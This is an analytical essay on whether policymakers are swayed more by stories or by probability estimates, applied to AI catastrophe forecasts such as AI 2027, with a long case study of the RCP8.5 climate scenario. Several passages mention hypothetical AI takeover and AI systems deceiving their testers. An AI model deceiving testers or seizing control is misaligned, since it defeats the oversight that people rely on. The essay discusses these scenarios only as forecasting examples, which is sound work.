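Legislators may pay more attention to a story when it is the sender's own. *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025) describes five randomised trials in which Penn State researchers emailed fact sheets about drug addiction to federal and state legislators who had already taken an interest in the subject. Each trial involved between 5,946 and 11,212 emails. In the first two trials, legislators clicked on the fact sheet significantly more often when the sender described their own experience of drug use or their reasons for studying it. In later trials the sender told someone else's story, and legislators opened the email, replied and clicked less often. Elizabeth Long, the lead researcher, suspects that telling someone else's story seems inauthentic.

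This could help explain why Congress reacted so quickly to Jacob Coxon, who described his own reasons for leaving Anthropic. People who write scenario forecasts are always telling someone else's story, and its characters are fictional.

Bochon, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Nudging policymakers on gendered impacts of policy*, also used borrowed stories. In spring 2022 they invited 263 policymakers in Canada's Northwest Territories to a ten-minute online briefing on how policies affect women and men differently. About three quarters were elected officials, and the rest were senior civil servants and advisers. About half of the invitations included stories about two women affected by public policies. Of the 133 people who received the stories, 4 attended (3.0 percent), compared with 10 of the 130 who received a plain invitation (7.7 percent).

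Bochon and colleagues call this a small backfiring effect, but 14 attendees are too few to establish one. If each attendee had been equally likely to come from either group, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would happen about 18 percent of the time. The two groups also accepted the invitation equally often, with 14 acceptances each, and the gap appeared only in attendance. Anyone who disliked the stories would more likely have declined at the start than accepted and not turned up. People who had not replied mentioned business trips, sudden changes of priorities and the hunting season when the organisers telephoned them.

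After the briefings, everyone received a link to a public pledge to promote fairer policymaking. Two people in the story group signed it, as did one in the control group. The trial provides no evidence that stories make officials more likely to attend a meeting, and only weak evidence that stories make them less likely to.

### What officials believe and remember

In *The Influence of Episodic Information on Political Elites*, Cruz (2025) found a much larger effect by giving officials a story that conflicted with a statistic. About 300 elected officials in Chile, from local councillors to members of Congress, took part. Some read that a patient called Jorge had had a very bad experience at a public hospital, but that only about 1 percent of its users complained. The others read that Jorge's experience had been excellent, but that about 20 percent of users complained. On a scale from 1 to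 10, officials rated the hospital with few complaints 4.3 and the hospital with many complaints 6.8. The effect was about as large among ordinary Chileans.

Cruz concludes that politicians ignore statistics, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The story and the figure always changed together, so the gap of 2.5 points is the effect of the story minus the effect of the figure. The story could have had an effect of 2.5 points and the figure none, or the story 4 points and the figure 1.5. The officials also had nothing to compare the figures with. Surveys that Cruz cites put the usual share of dissatisfied patients at about 17 percent, so 20 percent is close to normal. But 1 percent is exceptionally good, and the officials still gave that hospital the lower score because of one unhappy patient.

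The officials also remembered stories a little better. At the start of the survey, they read either about a man's complaint against the tax service or about the percentage of its users who complained. Later they wrote down what they remembered, and Cruz's coders scored the answers from 0 for nothing relevant to 2 for a specific and accurate memory. The average was 0.79 for the story and 0.59 for the statistic, so officials remembered neither well. In another test, officials chose which of two newspaper articles to read, and they were not detectably more likely to choose one with a headline about a particular person's experience.

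Memory matters because officials often decide weeks after they hear about a problem. Cruz cites research by Graeber and colleagues in which the effect of statistics on people's beliefs shrank by 73 percent within a day, while the effect of stories shrank by 32 percent. A story could therefore influence a later decision more than a statistic that was equally convincing at first.

### Support for a policy

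Legislators were harder to persuade when researchers asked about a policy that divides the parties. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, invited 7,387 state legislators to an online survey in autumn 2019 and analysed the answers of 623. One group read a 671-word story supporting policies such as childcare subsidies, about Alisha and Jason, a Denver couple struggling to find affordable childcare for their two children. Another group read a 521-word argument for the same policies without any characters. Others read the argument followed by a shorter version of the story, or read nothing. All of them rated the policies from 1 to 7 and said how likely they were to discuss them with colleagues, introduce them for debate or ask staff for a brief.

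Winett and colleagues expected the stories to do best, but concluded that stories can fail to persuade legislators and even reduce their support. *What Research Tells Us About Effective Advocacy Might Surprise You* (2022), published by RWJF, which funded the study, adds that the stories seemed to deepen existing political divides. Yet the same stories had raised support among the general public, especially people who had been most opposed.

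The damage was probably modest. Average support for the main policies across all the groups was 4.94 before the messages and 4.93 afterwards, so any losses were either small or offset by gains among other legislators. The sample was also unusual, since only 8 percent of the invited legislators ended up in the analysis, and women and Democrats were more likely to take part. But legislators could plausibly respond differently from the public, because they have to consider what a policy costs and how their party and voters will react, and a story about a sympathetic couple in Denver doesn't change those considerations.

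Even among the public, stories don't always do better than facts. *Messaging to Increase Public Support for Naloxone Distribution Policies* tested messages to Americans about naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. Without any message, 63.2 percent supported training emergency workers to use naloxone. Support was 77.4 percent among people who read facts and 80.5 percent among people who read a sympathetic story. Support for giving naloxone to drug users' friends and families was slightly higher with the facts (45.5 percent) than with the story (40.1 percent).

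*Narrative Premiums in Policy Persuasion* (Kawata, McElwain and Nakabayashi, 2022) found an advantage for stories in a survey of 15,000 people in Japan. A story about a single mother who depended on food banks raised support for spending on poverty more than a statistic about single parents did. However, the story mostly strengthened the views of people who already knew how common poverty was. If scenario forecasts work in the same way, they will do more to strengthen the views of officials who already worry about AI than to convert sceptics.

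*The narrative of policy change* (Page, Ruebeck and Walsh, 2023) reports the clearest advantage for a story. The researchers recruited about 6,000 Americans who accepted that people cause climate change, and told many of them about a big new climate law. This raised their belief that government responds to citizens, but by only 0.07 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Some of them then watched a five-minute cartoon about Annie, whose dog dies in a heatwave and who helps to organise a march that leads to a climate law. The cartoon raised the same belief by a further 0.5 standard deviations, enough to move an average person ahead of about 69 percent of the others.

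Annie's story also raised donations to climate lobbying groups by 19 percent and made people 54 percent more likely to look for a march nearby. It had no detectable effect on attempts to email Congress, the action that would have reached officials most directly. The cartoon showed ordinary people succeeding, and much of its effect seems to have come from hope and motivation. In the race ending of AI 2027, by contrast, humans lose control for good.

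None of these researchers tested whether a story changed what officials did about a bill, but others have tested whether expert briefings do. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes briefing about 75 legislators in a southern state, each on four bills he picked at random from a list of 16. The briefings made them more likely to cosponsor the bills. But *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023), which covers four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures, reports no evidence that lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' positions. If even experts who brief legislators on particular bills get mixed results, a click on an email is a poor guide to a later vote.

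### Changing minds about AI risk

Researchers have measured beliefs about AI risk before and after a persuasive message, in studies of experts and the public rather than officials. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. The experts rated nine statements, including one about whether people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, then read a randomly assigned short text and rated the statements again. The text was an extract from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a piece on alignment by Stuart Russell, or a neutral article from WIRED.

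The experts became slightly more worried on average, but the change could have been due to chance, and it was similar whichever text they had read. They found Russell's piece the most convincing. One complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to predicting the future by extending a line on a graph. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so Field could easily have missed a moderate effect. The texts also differed in many ways besides whether they told a story, and the readings took less than five minutes.

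A longer event changed people's views more. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. After his 13-minute talk, the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and then the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched the before-and-after survey answers of 89 people. The respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would kill or permanently disempower humanity, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent.

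The median makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and 50 and 70 percent are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges, so a few people near the middle could shift the median by 20 points. 61 percent of the audience gave the same answer both times, while 29 people raised their estimates and 6 lowered them. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. People who had heard little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average, and those who had heard a great deal raised theirs by 3. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

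These people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have felt that the speaker expected a higher number the second time. No comparison group heard a different talk or read a table of forecasts. The event is therefore reasonable evidence that an hour of argument can make newcomers more worried, at least immediately afterward, but it can't show whether a story would have persuaded them more than statistics.

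### Letters from the future

Tests on climate change have used stories closer in form to a scenario forecast. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), some of the 1,654 participants read an AI-written letter presented as coming from an adult or a child living in the future, while others read a factual climate report. Citrini's memo, in which an analyst looks back from 2028, uses much the same device as the letters. On a seven-point scale, support for climate policy was 0.01 points lower after the adult's letter than after the report, and 0.05 points lower after the child's. Given the margins of error, the letters' advantage over the report could be at most 0.2 points. The letters made no difference to donations either.

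The comparison suggests that someone with good facts gains little by presenting them as a message from the future. The letters may still have raised support, since the factual report may have raised it too. Most people have also heard a great deal about climate change, so they may not learn much from one more letter.

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, had more success when people wrote themselves into the story. Their AI system asks about a person's life, sets up a future event and suggests phrases while the person describes living through it. In one experiment, 1,007 people took part, and those using the system imagined waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the other, which had 894 participants, they imagined a cyberattack on satellites. For comparison, some people read an expert's story on the same topic, and others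 used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the system's advantage in standard deviations:

| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk feels, compared with the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk feels, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support, compared with the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
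| Policy support, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

The system made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but it clearly raised policy support only for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because satellite security divides people less than science funding does. They also measured attitudes differently in the two experiments, which could explain part of the difference in policy support.

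The experts' stories are more like what an official would normally read, and the table allows a rough estimate of their effect. For the satellite attack, the system's story scored 0.90 higher than unrelated writing on closeness and 0.38 higher than the expert's story, so the expert's story raised closeness by about 0.52. By the same subtraction, it raised policy support by only 0.13. For science funding, the expert's story made the issue feel closer by about 0.44 but didn't raise support at all. Readers can evidently feel that an issue is close without wanting the government to do much more about it.

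### From one patient to a catastrophe

Most of the stories that researchers have tested on officials concern one person's present hardship. A legislator who doubts the story of Alisha and Jason can look up how many families can't afford childcare, but there is no such count of countries that have lost control of an AI. The statistical alternative to a scenario like AI 2027 is a probability estimate, which depends on somebody's judgement rather than a count. None of these experiments tested the choice an adviser faces between giving officials a dated scenario and giving them a probability estimate for the same catastrophe.

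The usual explanation for why stories persuade may not apply to scenarios either. Cruz and others think that vivid details about a person produce an emotional response, which makes the information more convincing and easier to remember. AI 2027 is mostly about companies, governments and AI systems, and has few characters for a reader to pity. The explanation fits *The Day After* much better, because the film shows families dying in Kansas.

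But a scenario can help an official in ways none of these researchers measured. Someone who reads AI 2027 might keep the same estimate of the chance of a takeover and still learn that spies could steal a model, or that a committee might have to rely on the AI it is supposed to control. Pierre Wack wanted his scenarios at Shell to give this kind of understanding. To test for it, researchers would have to ask officials what they would do in a crisis and see whether those who had read a scenario gave better answers.

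The length of exposure also differs. Legislators in the childcare study read for an average of two and a half minutes, while the AI 2027 exercise lasts four hours. The exercise could therefore have a much larger effect, but an official who agrees to spend an afternoon on AI risk is probably already interested.

The experiments give some indication of when a scenario is most likely to change minds. The Harvard talk and the As-If Machine both had larger effects on people who knew less about the subject, and the childcare results show what can happen when legislators already have a party position. AI was new to many state legislators in 2021. By September 2026, Congress had heard many warnings, and most of the members calling for urgent action were Democrats. If AI safety becomes a party issue, the childcare results will be a better guide than the 2021 emails.

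Researchers could run a better test by emailing state legislators about the same AI risk, presented as a short scenario, a probability estimate, or both, and sending a fourth group nothing. They could then use public records to see who cosponsored bills on AI. If 10 percent of legislators would cosponsor such a bill anyway, an experiment with about 1,800 legislators in each group could reliably detect a rise to 13 percent. That would be a large effect for one email, so researchers would probably have to brief legislators in person or repeat the experiment over several years.

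## How officials read probabilities of catastrophe

State legislators clicked on expert information about AI roughly as often as on stories, but clicks don't show how officials interpret a probability once they read it. Numbers convey a forecaster's meaning better than words do. Even so, a probability of AI catastrophe may not persuade an official on its own, because experts' estimates differ enormously and the figure doesn't show what difference a decision would make.

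### A "serious possibility" in 1951

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that oversaw the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent put the chance of an attack at about 65 percent. This startled the planner, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds.

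In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls that he then asked the other board members what they had meant. They had all agreed to the wording, but their answers ranged from a 20 percent to an 80 percent chance of an attack. The wording had hidden a disagreement that the board should have argued out before issuing the estimate.

Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that gave each phrase a range of odds:

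| Phrase | Chance of the event |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% |
| Probable | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 2–12% |

Some of Sherman Kent's colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought his chart of probability phrases gave language a false precision, and he gave up trying to make it compulsory. American intelligence agencies later adopted similar lists of phrases. In 2015, the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts not to express likelihood in percentages.

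Kent's chart works badly for catastrophes. A 10 percent chance of human extinction would be "almost certainly not", and a 15 percent chance falls in a gap between two phrases. Kent noticed a milder form of this problem when he wrote that a 30 percent chance of something important is highly significant, but that calling it "improbable" would make it sound easy to dismiss.

Kent reserved the word "possible", without any adjective, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and hoped it would prompt officials to make contingency plans. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think nobody has a sound basis for a probability of AI catastrophe, could call such a catastrophe "possible" in this sense. But Kent also knew that officials push for more than this. They tell experts that they need a figure for planning and will otherwise get one from people who know less.

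### How people respond to words and numbers

Official lists of probability phrases don't fully solve Kent's problem, that readers interpret the same phrase differently. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) tested such a list on 1,202 people. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when they saw numbers, with or without the phrases, than when they saw the phrases alone.

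Some intelligence professionals still worry that numbers make guesses look scientific and so encourage rash decisions. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on national security officials, most of them military officers. In one hypothetical case, American troops planned to rescue three hostages from a compound in Syria. Some officials read that the hostages were "likely" to be there and that, if so, the troops were "very likely" to get them out alive. Other officials read these chances as percentages, 65 percent and 80 percent respectively.

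Among 199 officials, average support for the raid was 5.33 out of 7 for those who read the probabilities in words and 4.52 for those who read them in numbers. Those who saw numbers were also more willing to wait for more information. Friedman and colleagues leave open why this happened. One possible reason is that readers can multiply numbers. Multiplying 65 percent by 80 percent gives the raid a 52 percent chance of success, slightly better than even, but "likely" followed by "very likely" sounds much more promising.

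The effect may not be general. Another 208 officials read the hostage story as well as stories about a drone strike and aid to local security forces. Their support fell by a similar amount in the same version of the hostage story, but numbers made no clear difference across all the stories together. In every story, acting was the risky choice. An official who sees a pause in AI development as the risky action might respond to numbers by becoming more cautious about the pause rather than about AI.

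Experts also have less room to exaggerate when they give numbers. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2025), 145 academic social scientists told 66 policymakers how well real policies had worked. They could give a number, such as a rise of 3 percentage points, or a phrase, such as "moderate effect". According to Policymakers Lab's summary of the study, experts chose words 12.5 percent of the time when they had an incentive to be accurate and 41 percent when they had an incentive to make the effect seem large.

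The social scientists seldom overstated a number, because that felt like lying, but they were comfortable exaggerating in words. The effects they conveyed in words were 49 percent larger, and policymakers believed them. This is a good reason to ask for a number whenever an advocate calls a danger "serious". Asking for one may do less to restrain forecasters of AI catastrophe, however, because the social scientists knew the correct figure, while a forecaster who privately believes 20 percent but says 30 contradicts no published result.

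Vague words can also mislead an official who consults several experts. Chicago Booth's *More People Will Buy Insurance If You Reframe the Odds* describes studies in which people who saw several forecasts of a baseball game made extreme predictions more often when the forecasts were in words rather than numbers. If three witnesses tell a senator that an AI disaster is "likely", the senator may conclude that it is very likely, although three estimates of 60 percent would average 60 percent.

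### Estimates from near zero to near certainty

An official who asks AI experts how likely a catastrophe is may get very different answers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from well-known people in the field, ranging from less than 0.01 percent (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99.9 percent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Geoffrey Hinton says 10 to 20 percent, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei says 10 to 25 percent. Some of these people may be estimating different things, since "doom" can mean human extinction, a permanent loss of power or a broader catastrophe.

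Most of the disagreement remains even when everyone is given the same definition. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 1,321 AI researchers for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Kauk (2026) calculates that the middle 90 percent of the researchers' answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The median was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, so an adviser could honestly give an official either figure as the average view.

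Either average may also reflect few people's actual views. Field found that AI experts fall into two clusters, those who see AI as a tool that people can control and those who see it as an agent that people can't control. Even though 43 percent of these experts thought people generally overstate catastrophic risks, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. So experts who disagree about a probability may still agree that a precaution is sensible.

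Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study that compared AI experts with superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.38 percent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the AI experts gave 3 percent. Neither group has a record of predicting extinctions, so an official has to decide whether skill at predicting elections and wars matters more than knowledge of the technology.

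Officials who ask a chatbot will probably see much less disagreement. Kauk asked 241 language models the survey question, and the middle 90 percent of their answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, with a median of 10. About 18 percent of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The models are probably repeating an average of what people have written, so their similar answers aren't independent evidence that 10 percent is right.

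### How the question changes the answer

Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the year by which machines would have a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at every task. They asked the other half how likely this was by fixed years. The first method put the 50 percent point in 2040, 17 years away, and the second put it in 2057, 34 years away. Sarma and colleagues say that such changes in wording can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years. Both estimates are now old, but newer surveys could easily have the same problem.

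Wording may also affect estimates of extinction. When Grace and colleagues asked about extinction or disempowerment from any AI advance, 47 percent of respondents put the probability at 10 percent or more. When they asked other respondents only about cases in which humans couldn't control AI, 51 percent put it that high. The second question covers only some of the cases in the first, so its probability can't be higher. The gap is small enough to be chance, but the conjunction fallacy would also produce it.

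A much larger effect appeared in a 2023 survey of the public by the Forecasting Research Institute. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* reports that the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the odds of a lightning strike. The examples probably pulled some answers down, while the percentage scale may have discouraged people from going below 1 percent. Experts who have thought about the question for years are probably less easily swayed, but when legislators see a poll of voters on AI extinction, the results could reflect the answer format more than public fear.

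Some published figures are presented as probabilities but measure something else. The same critique describes a survey in which the institute asked AI experts what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average answer for rapid progress was 23 percent, which the institute announced as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. But someone who is 51 percent sure that 30 percent of the panel will choose an option gives the same answer as someone who is 99 percent sure. The institute corrected its report after readers objected.

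### From one probability to two

Even a figure that every expert accepted might not help an official. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters answer conditional questions, such as how a forecast would change under a different investment or a diplomatic agreement. An invented example shows why. Suppose that forecasters tell an official there is a 20 percent chance of an AI takeover by 2040. Congress is considering a law that would make companies shut down any AI that inspectors catch deceiving its testers, and the forecasters all give the law a 25 percent chance of passing. They could agree on the 20 percent while expecting very different things from the law:

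| What the forecaster expects | Risk if the law passes | Risk if it doesn't | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors catch most dangerous systems | 8% | 24% | 20% |
| Companies easily evade the inspections | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A less careful foreign rival takes the lead | 23% | 19% | 20% |

If inspectors catch most dangerous systems, for example, the overall risk is a quarter of 8 percent plus three quarters of 24 percent, or 20 percent.

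Unlike the bare 20 percent, the conditional figures give the official a reason to vote for or against the law. An official who believes that inspections would work has a strong case for the law, because it would then cut the risk by 16 percentage points. One who expects companies to evade inspections should ask for a different law, and one who fears the foreign rival should vote no. An undecided official can ask staff how easily a company could fool an inspector and how far behind the rival is, which are both much easier to investigate than the probability of a takeover.

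The official still has to decide whether a 16-point cut is worth the law's downsides. Sarma and colleagues point out that two people can accept the same forecast and choose differently because they have different values or constraints.

Conditional forecasts can mislead officials when a policy is a response to danger. Suppose a proposed law would lower the risk of AI takeover from 40 to 30 percent if there has been a serious AI accident, and from 10 to 5 percent if there hasn't. If Congress would pass the law after an accident but not otherwise, forecasters will correctly say that the risk is 30 percent if the law passes and 10 percent if it doesn't. The law would look harmful, although it lowers the risk in both situations. Officials can avoid this mistake by asking how the risk would change if Congress passed the law now, with no new accident.

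Kokotajlo told the Senate there was an even chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown. To judge his proposed limit on computing power for research, a senator would also need to know the chance of full automation with that limit in force.

Some evidence suggests that officials consider numbers about what a policy would achieve. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) asked 1,713 American local government workers to choose between invented programmes on subjects such as housing. The workers were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. No other feature had a third as much influence. Few of the participants were elected, and housing programmes are very different from policies to prevent an AI takeover, but the result supports telling officials how much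 a policy would reduce the danger instead of how large the danger is.

Spohn and colleagues also found two ways such a number could mislead. Large effects drew over 10 percentage points more recommendations when they were stated as percentage changes than when they were stated as changes in percentage points. In the invented example, an advocate could say the law cuts the risk by two thirds, an opponent could say it cuts the risk by 16 points, and both would be right. The workers also paid little attention to where the number came from. Citing a randomised experiment instead of a focus group raised support by only 2.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Officials might therefore trust a forecaster's guess about a law as readily as a measured result.

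### Scoring forecasts and learning from them

The best argument for stating probabilities as numbers is that people can check how accurate they are. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected more than 60,000 judgments from 1,894 national security officials, mostly about current facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that officials gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time.

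Friedman scored each judgment by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Someone who says 90 percent scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false, so lower scores are better and confident mistakes raise the score sharply. Officials who first spent about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who didn't. This is a useful improvement for two minutes of reading, but both averages are worse than the 0.25 that officials would have scored by answering 50 percent to everything.

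Using words instead of numbers probably wouldn't cure the overconfidence. In the 2017 study, officials made more extreme and less accurate estimates when they used numbers, mainly because of the weakest estimators. But Friedman's later and much larger study found similar overconfidence in both formats. Using words can also lose information. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) found that 888,328 forecasts of world events became less accurate when rounded into the broad categories that phrases stand for.

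Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction in time to learn from it. Conditional forecasts are harder still to score. If a forecast gives one probability for the case where Congress passes a law and another for the case where it doesn't, only one of them can be checked against what happens. Forecasters can still build a track record on nearer events, such as whether someone steals an advanced model by a certain date. Sarma and colleagues note that AI forecasting has few such results so far.

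They also suggest that officials agree in advance on measurable triggers for changing their plans. One of their examples is AI automating more than half of AI research, at which point anyone planning for AGI to arrive slowly should reconsider. An official who can't tell whether the risk of extinction is 5 percent or 16 percent can still plan around that threshold, but would need AI companies to disclose how much of their research AI does.

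## The risk of planning around one vivid scenario

A scenario can be convincing at every step and still be unlikely as a whole. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole scenario is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. With twenty such steps, it is about 1 percent. A government that plans only for that scenario is preparing for a sequence of events that probably won't happen.

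Climate research had this problem for years. Hundreds of papers treated an extreme scenario called RCP8.5 as the expected future, and politicians were still using the mistake against climate science in 2026.

### Why added detail convinces people

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that even professional forecasters can find a detailed story more probable than a simpler one. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both the same suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland.

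An invasion and a suspension together can't be more likely than a suspension alone, because every future that contains both contains a suspension. But the forecasters' average estimate was 0.47 percent when the question included the invasion and 0.14 percent when it didn't. They also thought a 30 percent fall in American oil consumption was more likely when it was paired with a dramatic rise in oil prices (0.36 percent against 0.22 percent).

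Each forecaster saw only one version of a question, so none gave contradictory answers. An official who reads a scenario also sees only one version and has no shorter one to compare it with.

The error seems to depend on a link between cause and effect. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. The second answer was wrong for the same reason as before, but 58 percent chose it. When the question gave the age of an unrelated man instead, only 29 percent of another group made the mistake. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people judge how likely the effect is once the cause has happened, then use this higher figure as an anchor when they judge the whole story.

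The experiment with the forecasters doesn't show which estimate was wrong. Those who saw the shorter question may have guessed too low because they couldn't think of anything that would make the superpowers break off relations. If so, the longer version corrected an oversight. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set bounds on its probability. For example, anyone who puts the chance of both an invasion and a suspension at 0.47 percent must put the chance of a suspension at 0.47 percent or more. But Tversky and Kahneman object to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities.

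Merely imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then tended to expect the result it had imagined. In a 1985 experiment, Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues described an invented disease to students. Students who imagined having familiar symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who tried to imagine obscure symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to.

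Officials might underrate the slow loss of control in Paul Christiano's 2019 story simply because it is much harder to picture than an AI that breaks out and attacks.

### One path or many

Scenario writers can reply that they never expected every detail to come true, and that their story represents many paths to the same ending. Those paths may be likely as a group even if each one is unlikely. This reply works only if the ending remains likely when a step in the story fails.

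Take the ten-step story again, and suppose that when a step fails, events sometimes find another way to the same ending. Each step then keeps the ending possible with a probability of 80 percent plus some share of the remaining 20:

| Share of failures that events get around | Chance of the ending |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Half | 35% |
| Three quarters | 60% |
| Nine tenths | 82% |

Some steps in *AI 2027* have obvious substitutes. If China never steals OpenBrain's model, an American competitor could still pressure OpenBrain to hurry. Other steps have no substitute. If companies can reliably give AI the goals they intend, it is hard to see how the story could still end with a misaligned AI in power. If a step with no substitute has a 20 percent chance of happening, the ending can't be more likely than 20 percent, however many substitutes the other steps have.

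A writer who defends a story as one of many possible paths can't also use a specific event in it, such as a theft or a committee vote, to justify a specific precaution. The story then supports only precautions that would help on most of the paths.

One story can also make a danger look too small. Tversky and Kahneman point out that scenarios favour outcomes that need a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, over outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. If a plan needs ten independent safeguards to hold, and each has a 90 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one fails is 65 percent. Yet any particular failure is unlikely, and a story about it could seem far-fetched. The main story of *AI 2040* ends happily, so it could lead readers to underestimate the chance of failure.

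### The worst case that became business as usual

RCP8.5 describes a future in which greenhouse gases and other human influences trap 8.5 more watts of heat per square metre by 2100 than in preindustrial times. Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011) write in *RCP 8.5* that the scenario's main purpose was to provide input for an international comparison of climate models. It assumes a large population, slow growth in incomes, modest technological progress and no climate policy.

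RCP8.5 was the highest of four pathways. Climate models need so much computing power that researchers can run only a few scenarios, so they want ones that lead to clearly different amounts of warming. An extreme scenario is useful because it makes the effect of greenhouse gases easier to tell apart from natural variation.

Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, attributes the scenario's change of role to delay and careless wording. The four pathways were a stopgap until energy researchers could finish a fuller set, which arrived in 2017, about five years late. RCP8.5 was the only one of the four without any climate policy, so in the meantime it became the obvious choice for showing what would happen if governments did nothing. But about nine in ten of the published scenarios without climate policy had lower emissions than RCP8.5.

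Riahi and colleagues had also described RCP8.5 as "a high-emission business as usual scenario". They meant it was at the high end of possible futures without climate policy, but hundreds of later papers simply called it business as usual. Riahi told Hausfather that he wished he had been clearer.

By 2019 the scenario looked doubtful even for a world without climate policy. It required 6.5 times as much coal in 2100 as the world was using in 2019, although coal use had peaked in 2014. Experts still disagreed about how unlikely it was. In one survey, energy specialists gave it a 5 percent chance, assuming no climate policy, while a study co-written by the economist William Nordhaus found a 35 percent chance that emissions would exceed the scenario's.

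In January 2020, Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that researchers should stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, replied that he was happy to drop the words "business as usual", but that doing so was "just not very substantive". This is fair for a climate modeller, since the label doesn't change how the atmosphere responds to carbon dioxide, but a city deciding how high to build a sea wall needs to know whether a scenario is the expected future or one of the worst.

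That August, *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) offered a stronger defence. Total emissions up to then were within 1 percent of those in RCP8.5, and the scenario was the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies. This was a good reason to keep using it for the next few decades, but a much weaker one to trust its figures for 2100, because emissions scenarios usually start close together and separate later. The same caution applies to the later chapters of AI 2027, however accurate the early ones have been.

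The newest set of scenarios leaves out emissions that high. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, call such emissions "implausible" because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and emissions have grown more slowly. The highest of their seven proposed scenarios is meant to be "as high as plausible" and assumes that governments undo existing policies. Pielke, a long-standing critic of RCP8.5, calculates that projected emissions in the final version of this scenario are less than half those in RCP8.5's direct successor.

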